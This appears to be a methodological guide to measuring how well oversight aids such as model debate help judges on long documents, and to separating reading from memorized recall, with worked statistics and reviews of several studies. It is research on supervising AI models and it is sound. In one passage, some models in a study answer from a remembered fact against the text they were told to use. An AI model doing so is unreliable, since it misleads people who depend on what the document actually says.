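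| 4 | Her nephew Tom trusts the clock and misses his train. | Tom stays to help the organist find the fault and misses his train. |
| 6 | Tom finds the will in the tower, stained with oil. | Tom finds the will in the organ loft, covered in dust. |
| 8 | A lawyer notices the oil and suspects Mrs. Harrow, who has the only key to the tower. | A lawyer notices the dust and suspects Mrs. Harrow, who has the only key to the organ loft. |

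Replacing "clock" with "organ" throughout would create nonsense, such as an organ that stops at ten past four. If the tester changed only the first chapter, the oil on the will would still point to the clock, and a careful reader could defend either answer.

A good question for this test is "Why did Tom miss his train?" In the altered story, he stayed to help the organist, whereas in the original the clock had stopped. The question doesn't mention the will, so a model can't answer it just by finding the sentence about the hiding place.

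### Scoring three outcomes

The tester should sort answers into three groups: those that match the altered text ("read"), those that match the original ("remembered") and the rest ("other"). Marking answers only as right or wrong would lose the main advantage of an altered text, which is that some wrong answers reveal recall.

Suppose there are 200 such questions, each with four options: the new answer, the original answer and two answers that are wrong in both versions. The table gives invented results for two models.

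| Outcome | Example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | He stayed to help the organist. | 130 | 130 |
| Remembered | The church clock had stopped. | 40 | 24 |
| Other | He overslept, or he went to the wrong station. | 30 | 46 |

Both models score 65 percent. A model can also choose the original answer by guessing, so the raw count of remembered answers overstates recall. If the three wrong options are equally tempting, wrong guesses should be split about evenly among them. Model A chose the two "other" options an average of 15 times each, so about 15 of its 40 remembered answers were probably guesses. The remaining 25, or 12.5 percent of all its answers, suggest recall. For Model B, the same calculation leaves 24 − 23 = 1, which is no sign of recall.

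The original answer may be more tempting because it makes a better story. To check this, the tester can ask people who have never read the original to answer the same questions without the text, and see whether they favor that answer. The tester should label each reply by its final answer. If a model mentions the stopped clock from the original but answers that Tom helped the organist, the reply counts as reading the altered text. The count of remembered answers therefore measures how often memory overrode the text, which may be much less often than the model recognized the story.

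### Rewriting the evidence with LastingBench

Altering a long document by hand takes a lot of work. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automated most of that work for four question sets from *LongBench*.

1. **Detect.** Ask a model the question without the document. Then supply the document and ask the question in different words, and again in a form that contradicts the original. Flag the question if the model answers correctly without the document, gets the reworded question wrong or still gives the original answer to the contradictory one.
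2. **Locate.** Have a reasoning model answer the reworded question from the document. Use its answer and reasoning to search for the most relevant passages, then check that the model can answer from those passages alone. If it can't, search again.
3. **Rewrite.** Have a model write several versions of the passages that contradict the original facts. Choose one and put it back in the document. In the paper's illustration, "Dubai" becomes "Mars".
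4. **Compare.** Test models on the original and rewritten documents.

The method used DeepSeek-R1 for detection and revised between 61 and 81 percent of the questions in each set, probably far more than the model had memorized. A model can fail on a reworded question because the new wording is unclear. On one set, Phi-4 scored 17 points higher on the reworded questions than on the originals.

The choice in the third step relies on perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The method chooses the version with the largest value of

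perplexity(question) − perplexity(question, given the rewritten passage).

The difference seems to measure how relevant the passage is to the question, because it is large when the passage makes the question easier to predict. Fang and colleagues instead interpret a large difference as a sign that the passage strongly contradicts what the model knows.

The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the official ones, before and after rewriting, for six of the 11 models tested. MuSiQue is a set of questions that each combine several simpler ones.

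| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 → 45 | 72 → 55 | 51 → 39 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72 → 42 | 72 → 53 | 57 → 41 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 → 41 | 83 → 53 | 35 → 35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 → 33 | 60 → 53 | 36 → 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 48 | 53 → 59 | 29 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 → 41 | 49 → 45 | 23 → 33 |

On the fourth set, MultiFieldQA, the changes ranged from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 11. Fang and colleagues conclude that memory inflated the original scores and that the new ones are more trustworthy. Recall probably caused some of the drop, since GPT-4o could answer 41 percent of the HotpotQA questions without the documents.

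However, the rewriting changed how hard the questions were. Five of the 11 models did better on the rewritten MuSiQue questions, which a loss of memorized answers can't explain. The method also changes only the passages that its search finds, so a model might choose the old answer because it carefully read a missed passage that still supports it.

Fang and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with a random alternative. This lowered GPT-4o's HotpotQA score from 69 to 49 percent, while their main method lowered it to 45 percent, so most of the drop did not depend on how the new facts were chosen. They take the main method's lower score as evidence that the method resists memorization better, but the score could equally mean that the passages were less coherent. For the rewritten documents, they report only how well answers matched the new answer key. Counting how often models gave the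 old answer would have helped to distinguish recall from confusion.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) rewrites documents more thoroughly, but to train models rather than test them. It starts with 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, company filings and technical standards, favoring those from the previous six months. It reports that documents written entirely by models tend to be simple and similar, which is a good reason to start from real ones. It also notes that the rewriting isn't guaranteed to be perfect.

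### Adding to a known story

*PRELUDE* leaves the book unchanged and gives the model a short prequel, an account of a character's life before the story begins. The model must decide whether the prequel is consistent with the book. In one prequel, Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born in London, which contradicts the novel because it gives his birthplace as Cambridge.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o wrote the prequels, and four people who knew the books well labeled 795 of them, covering 13 books. *PRELUDE* argues that models can't easily answer from memory because the prequels are new and no study guide contains the answers. It also argues that the task usually requires the whole book. For example, in one prequel, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, becomes an expert on poisons by studying an Indian medical text. The annotators rejected it partly because he never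 shows such expertise in the novel, and checking that means going through all his scenes.

The paper reports that 88 percent of the prequels require evidence from several parts of the book. This seems to include every prequel except the 94 that a single detail contradicts, since the other 701 are 88 percent of the 795 total. Counting the consistent prequels is reasonable, because a reader can't rule out a contradiction without checking the whole book. But a model can still guess that a prequel is consistent because it sounds plausible.

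Three people and several models judged the same 100 prequels. Guessing would be right about half the time. The last column counts an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. The researchers checked the reasoning by hand for some of the results.

| Who answered | What they had | Correct answer | Correct answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Familiarity with the book | 82% | 79% |
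| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No text | 68.7% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Excerpts | 63.3% | not checked |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No text | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Excerpts | 66% | 47% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Web search | 63% | 51% |

The best model score came from a model that was not given the text. So although *PRELUDE* does a good job of preventing answer contamination, a model can still recall the book and reason from that. The human judges may have done much the same, since they already knew the books, and the researchers attribute some of the judges' mistakes to faulty memory.

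The results are also weak evidence of how well a model reads a whole book, because the excerpts totaled about 20,000 tokens, while the books averaged 408,000. A book of that length fits in a million-token context window, so a tester could run the task with the full text, but would still need the no-document control.

### Does an altered text test reading?

A model may understand the altered story and still give the original answer, that the clock had stopped, because it treats the change as a mistake. The test would then measure whether the model answers from the text when the text conflicts with what it learned in training. An unfamiliar story would create no such conflict, so the score on the altered story could understate how well the model handles unfamiliar ones.

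Yuan and colleagues found that some models identified a fact as wrong and answered with the true one. They count this as a failure to follow instructions, because their prompt told the models to answer only from the text. That is a fair reply if the test is meant to show how a model will handle real documents. A contract may contain an unusual clause, and a model that reports the usual one has made a serious error. But the reply doesn't answer the objection if the test is meant to measure reading ability, because a model can read well and still not follow the instructions.

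*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) uses three sets of 50 questions to separate reading comprehension from recall. The passages in the first set support what the model already knows, and those in the second contradict it. The third set replaces the people, places and other entities in both the passages and the questions with imaginary ones, so the model has no relevant knowledge. The paper concludes that only the imaginary set reliably measures language understanding.

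Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the original passages, 65 percent on the contradicting ones and 80 percent on the imaginary ones. The 15-point gap between the last two suggests that conflict with memory lowers the score. The 10-point gap between the original and imaginary passages suggests that familiarity raised the score on the originals. If the model had scored 65 percent on the imaginary passages too, conflict would be an unlikely explanation for the low score. Tighidet and colleagues found something similar with their invented versions of Wikipedia extracts, on which models did worse but seldom gave the original answers.

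Replacing real names with imaginary ones is enough for a short factual passage, but it won't disguise the plot of a famous novel. For a novel, the control has to be a new story of similar length and difficulty, with questions written under the same rules. The tester can also tell the model that the known story has been altered on purpose. If the model then stops giving most of the remembered answers, it was able to read the altered version all along.

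A judge's memory of the original document also distorts the measured benefit of an oversight aid. Suppose a judge must choose between the original answer and the altered one, and remembers the original for 30 percent of the questions. Without the text or the aid, it gets all of those wrong and guesses the rest, for a score of 0.7 × 50 = 35 percent. On an unfamiliar text, the aid would raise its accuracy from 50 to 75 percent. On the altered text, if the judge sticks to its remembered answers, the aid raises its score to 0.7 × 75 = 52.5 percent, an uplift of 17.5 points. If the aid works as well on the remembered questions as on the others, the score rises to 75 percent, an uplift of 40 points. Neither uplift matches the 25 points that the aid would provide on an unfamiliar text, although an unaided score well below 50 percent makes it easy to see that the judge is recalling the original.

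## Running a held-out trial of an oversight aid

Altering a text can reveal that a model is relying on recall, but it also distorts the uplift from the aid. To learn how much an aid will help with new documents, a tester has to try it on held-out ones. Running the same trial on well-known documents shows how much recall would have changed the result. This gives a two-by-two design in which known and held-out documents are each judged with and without the aid.

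### Setting up the trial

Suppose the aid is a debate between two copies of a model, meant to help people answer questions about novels they haven't read.

1. Write down the claim before collecting results. It should name the aid, the judges, the kind of document and the smallest uplift worth having, such as 10 points over the judges' accuracy with the question alone.
2. Fix the aid and choose the judges. Record the model versions, prompts and word limits, turn off web search, and do any tuning on other books.
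3. Pair each known novel with a held-out one of similar genre, length and setting. Check both for recall, because a famous book that the models barely remember is no use as a known one.
4. Have the same people write the questions for both sets, under the same rules and without using summaries. Each question should need evidence from distant parts of the book.
5. Have other people read each book in full and settle the answers before any model sees the questions.
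6. Exclude human judges from any book they already know.
7. Run the aided and unaided conditions on both sets.

A question such as "Who knew about the debt before the funeral?" might depend on a letter in chapter 3 and a conversation in chapter 20. To check that a question needs both, the tester can show several people only the more useful chapter. If most of them can answer from that chapter alone, the question needs rewriting.

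The tester needs two groups of people who have read the whole book. If the tester drops every question on which the first group disagrees, that group will score 100 percent on the rest by construction, so a second group should answer the final questions to show how well people do with the whole book. Paying two groups to read whole books is expensive, so it makes sense to hire people who have already read them, as NoCha did.

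Before the trial, the tester can screen the judges by showing them a long list of titles and asking which ones they have read, seen as a film or heard about in detail. A few invented titles on the list will identify people who tick everything. Dropping judges who say after the trial that they recognized the story would remove different kinds of people from the two conditions. Only the aided judges see quotations, so more of them will recognize it.

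A model judge can answer the same question with and without the aid in separate prompts. A person would remember the first attempt, so the tester should assign people to conditions at random and give each person only one question per book. Trials with people are slow. The judging alone took over a thousand hours in the trial by Khan and colleagues.

### Interpreting the results

The table gives invented results for human judges and for a model judge.

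| Judge | Documents | Without the aid | With the aid | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Known | 58% | 84% | 26 points |
| People | Held-out | 57% | 75% | 18 points |
| Model | Known | 70% | 86% | 16 points |
| Model | Held-out | 52% | 70% | 18 points |

The main result is the uplift of 18 points on held-out novels. For human judges, the uplift was 8 points larger on novels the debaters already knew. These judges didn't know the books, and their unaided scores were almost the same on both sets, so the extra points probably came from what the debaters remembered.

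Similar uplifts on the two sets are reassuring only if the unaided scores are also similar. The model judge's uplifts differ by only 2 points, but its unaided score was 18 points higher on the known novels, so it probably recalled about 37.5 percent of the answers, or (70 − 52)/(100 − 52). That recall alone would have cut the uplift from 18 points to about 11, but the debaters' memory added about 5 points, which hid most of the loss.

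The 8-point difference for people could also arise because the known novels have clearer plots, which are easier to argue about. The tester can check this on part of the material with human debaters who read the books for the trial, as Michael and colleagues did. If their debates help equally on both sets, a difference between the books probably doesn't explain the result.

A tester who only wants to know whether the aid works on new documents can skip the known novels and spend the money on more held-out ones.

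### Why the number of documents matters

A trial that asks five questions about each of 30 held-out novels provides less evidence than one that asks a single question about each of 150. For example, a debater that misunderstands a novel's plot may mislead the judge on all five questions about it.

The design effect measures this loss. If each document has m questions, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two questions about the same document, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent questions by a factor of

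1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This is because the sum of m results, each with variance σ², has variance mσ² plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different questions, for a total of mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With m at 5 and ρ at 0.1, the factor in brackets is 1.4, so 150 questions give about as much information as 107 independent ones. When the trial measures uplift, each question's result is its aided score minus its unaided score, so book difficulty that is equal in both conditions cancels out and doesn't raise ρ.

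Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect for Anthropic's models on two reading tests. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, which has three or four. Squaring these ratios gives the design effects, which imply that ρ was roughly 0.5 on DROP and 0.1 on RACE-H. These estimates are for plain scores, so a tester should run a small pilot to estimate ρ for the uplift.

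With the design effect added, Miller's formula for the number of questions needed is

n = 7.84 × V/δ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Here δ is the size of the effect and V is the variance of the result for one question. The constant 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level.

For the human judges on held-out novels, δ is 0.18. If the aided and unaided answers are independent, V is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.57 × 0.43, or about 0.433. The tester would then need 105 questions if the questions were independent of each other. With five questions per novel, the tester needs 147 questions and about 30 novels if ρ is 0.1, or 315 questions and 63 novels if ρ is 0.5.

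Detecting the 8-point difference between known and held-out novels takes a far larger sample. All four scores contribute to the variance, which raises V to 0.81, and δ is only 0.08. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1.

| Questions per novel | Design effect | Questions needed in each set | Novels needed in each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | about 990 | about 990 |
| 5 | 1.4 | about 1,390 | about 278 |
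| 20 | 2.9 | about 2,880 | about 144 |
| 50 | 5.9 | about 5,860 | about 117 |

The trial would need about 99 novels in each set, no matter how many questions the tester writes about each book. Few testers could run a trial that large. With 30 novels per set and five questions per novel, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be 18 ± 12 points for the held-out uplift and 8 ± 17 points for the difference. A trial of this size could show that the aid works on new novels, but not how much recall inflates the result on known ones. Finding no significant difference would be very weak evidence that recall had no effect.

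When books have different numbers of questions, the simplest way to get a confidence interval is to resample whole books. A program draws 30 books at random from the 30, allowing repeats, keeps all their questions and recalculates the uplift. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 percent too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate standard errors that account for grouping.

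The analysis should also account for grouping by human judge, because some people are better at judging debates than others. Asking a model judge the same question many times averages out randomness in its replies, but it is no substitute for more books, because the result still depends on the same 30 novels.

### Building a twin of an old test

A tester may instead want to know how much exposure has inflated scores on an existing public test. The ideal comparison would be with a holdout, a random part of the test that its creators never published, but few creators keep one. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) propose writing a "retro-holdout", a replacement for the missing holdout, years later. They check whether anyone can tell the new questions from the old ones, and compare models' scores on the two sets.

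Haimes and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common false beliefs. Its creators had selected many of the questions because a version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. Haimes and colleagues therefore imitated only the other questions in the "Misconceptions" category. They recommend starting each new question from a randomly chosen old one and matching its topic, phrasing and number of options. They also recommend that the new set contain the same kinds of mistakes as the old one. They wrote their new questions without using language models.

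The new set had to pass four tests.

- Models from before TruthfulQA should find both sets equally hard. The scores of three such models differed by between 1 and 3 points.
- The questions in the two sets should be similar in meaning, as measured by embeddings. The researchers compared the real sets with random reshufflings of the same questions.
- A classifier should be unable to separate the sets. BERT, trained to do this, was right 53.7 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.
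- People should be unable to separate them either. In 230 attempts, 23 people tried to pick the one new question out of three and were right 31.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 33.3 percent.

The researchers then ran 20 newer models on both sets. Some scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

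These gaps are good evidence of inflation, but their exact size is uncertain. The tests showed only that there was no significant difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on that comparison was 7 to 8 points, so the new questions could be several points harder. That could explain much of an 8.5-point gap, but not a 16-point one. Older models are also weak, and a weak model may do equally badly on two sets even if a strong model would do much better on one of them. Haimes and colleagues tried to compensate by giving the older models example questions and more than one guess.

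They also conclude that developers will game tests unless someone supervises them. The gaps don't show that, because accidental exposure would produce them too.

The four tests are fairly strict. GSM1k, a new set of school mathematics problems made to match the public set GSM8k, had passed its creators' comparisons with human solvers. Yet when Haimes and colleagues examined the 50 GSM1k problems then public, BERT could distinguish them from GSM8k problems slightly but significantly better than chance.

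A twin of QuALITY would be harder to build. It would need new stories as well as new questions, because new questions about the old stories would reveal only answer contamination. The writers would have to imitate magazine fiction from the 1950s well enough that neither readers nor a classifier could tell the new stories from the old ones. The difficulty test also wouldn't work as it did for TruthfulQA. A model from before QuALITY can't have seen the questions, but it may have read the stories, so recall could already raise its score on the old set. People who have read the stories in both sets would provide a better comparison.

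A published twin soon stops being useful because newer models may have trained on it. The twin of TruthfulQA is reliable only for models with training cutoffs before January 1, 2024, when parts of it went online.

### Keeping the documents secret

The simplest way to protect a held-out set is to keep it private and publish only the results and a few examples. Other researchers then can't test their own models on it, so some organizers offer hosted scoring, where researchers submit a model and the organizer runs the test and returns the score. The organizer should limit the number of submissions, because someone who can submit hundreds of versions can learn about the test from the scores alone.

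A tester who has to share files can put a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, in each one. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. But the string protects the test only if developers look for it, and it doesn't help them find copies without it, which for a published novel include every copy except the tester's.

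Testing a commercial model can leak the documents even if the company that runs it promises not to train on them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that the company receives the prompts as plain text, so the tester has to trust it to keep that promise and avoid accidents. The company usually won't hand over a copy of its model.

Their solution is a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in its memory. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check this against the software they agreed on. One side then uploads the model and the other uploads the test questions, and neither can read what the other uploaded. The team ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, this way on private questions from AILuminate, a safety test.

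This protection still depends on the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company not working together to break it, but that seems much safer than relying on one company's logging policy. It would be less convenient for debates with human judges, because the framework is designed to return only overall results and the judges need to read transcripts full of quotations. A tester without an enclave can reduce the risk by running every model and condition within a few days, before any company could train on the documents.

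Secrecy also makes a test harder to check, because people outside the project can't look for wrong answers in the key. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, suggest keeping a test secret only until it is over, like an exam. The organizers publish a hash of the encrypted questions, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Developers submit a final version of their model before seeing any questions. The organizers then run every model in the same way and release everything. The hash lets outsiders confirm that the organizers didn't change the questions after seeing the results. Requiring a final version prevents selective reporting. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that one company tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result.

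The drawback is that each set of questions works only once, so *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds new private tests from six months of recent research papers at a time. Its questions are easy to replace because a program makes them, for example by shuffling pieces of a paper for the model to put back in order. Questions that require people to read whole novels are harder to replace. A reasonable compromise for a long-document trial is to publish the hash first, release the questions, answers and transcripts for a random third of the books afterward, and let an outside auditor inspect the rest. For novels in copyright, the tester can release page references instead of the text.

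### Using tasks with checkable answers instead

Some researchers avoid hidden documents by using programming problems or puzzles, where a program can check the answer and the judge sees the whole task. Nobody has to read a full document for these trials, which test whether an aid improves the judge's reasoning.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate and consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require finding the rule that changes one colored grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution. In debate, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it, both argued their case, and then a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the proposer defended its solution alone. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to argue for an answer it believed was wrong.

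The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. A commenter on Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same experiments, objected that this measure could favor debate merely because judges approve fewer solutions in debates. The researchers responded with the accuracy figures in the last column.

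| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, macro-F1 | Gain over consultancy, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | +10.9 |

Debate helped significantly in the same three pairings on both measures, so the objection doesn't overturn the result, though the gains in accuracy were smaller. With mathematics problems added, debate helped in five of eight pairings. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds had no measurable effect.

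The gain depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers gave the first pairing's judge a simpler prompt, the gain in macro-F1 fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. With the original prompt and a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain fell to 3.3 points. In both cases, the scores with debate hardly changed, but the judge did much better with consultancy. A judge's memory of the text reduces uplift in the same way, by leaving less for the aid to add.

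Models could recall the programming problems too, because they come from public contests. Spiesberger and colleagues found reworded versions of most CodeForces problems in one model's training data. Checkable answers make the problems easier to score, but a tester would still need to compare results on old problems with results on ones written after the models' training cutoffs.

The answers can also be wrong. In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing them raised judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than most oversight aids do. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of that study's 16 comparisons. In one setup, two debaters each proposed a solution. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11 percent of the time after a debate and 62 percent after consultancy.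 The later study used different models and mostly different tasks, and had only one proposer, so it is unclear which change explains the difference in results.

Such trials are also hard to run with people. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience judged debates about what a piece of code would output. The team dropped this design after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus didn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

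### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for detecting this, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each contains correct and flawed solutions, and experts marked or described the errors. A model has to say whether a solution is flawed and, usually, what is wrong with it.

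Models could often tell that a solution was flawed without identifying the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but worse at finding the error. The hardest task used arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a faulty reason. The best model identified the fault 40 percent of the time and human experts 26 percent, although the experts often disagreed about what the fault was. Expert answers were uncertain in medicine too. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that for 97 of 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who answered chose the official answer, even though clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

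A long-document trial can ask judges which passage decided their verdict and compare it with the passages marked by people who read the whole document. If an aid raises accuracy but judges keep citing irrelevant passages, they may be relying on the debaters' confidence or, in the case of a model judge, on memory of the text.

None of these tasks shows whether an aid works on long documents. The solutions in the law, surgery and Lojban parts of *FindTheFlaws* average only 10 to 13 sentences, so the judge can read all of the material. With a 300-page contract, much of an aid's value is in finding the clause that matters and noticing that another clause 200 pages later changes its meaning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage in earlier experiments shrank when judges could see the story, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence.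 That is a good reason to use code and puzzles to study reasoning, but only a test on long documents can measure how well an aid finds evidence in them.

*FindTheFlaws* doesn't rule out recall either, because most of its questions come from public tests and textbooks. The Lojban questions are an exception, since a program generated the sentences at random.

### A checklist for published claims

- Were the documents too new or too private for every model in the study to have learned them? Obscurity alone is weak protection.
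- Does the study report each judge's accuracy without the aid, on the same questions? If it assumes that judges would have guessed, the uplift may be too high.
- Does the main result come from held-out documents? If it comes from known ones, the aid may do better or worse on new material.
- Could the aid have reminded a model judge of the text? Look for a run with irrelevant quotations from the same document, or for similar gains among people who didn't know it.
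- Did people who read the whole document settle the answers?
- How many documents did the study use, and do its error bars allow for several questions about each? Hundreds of questions about ten books are still only ten books.
- Can outsiders inspect at least some of the questions, answers and transcripts?
- Does the claim match the task? Success on short stories or code is weak evidence about a 300-page contract.
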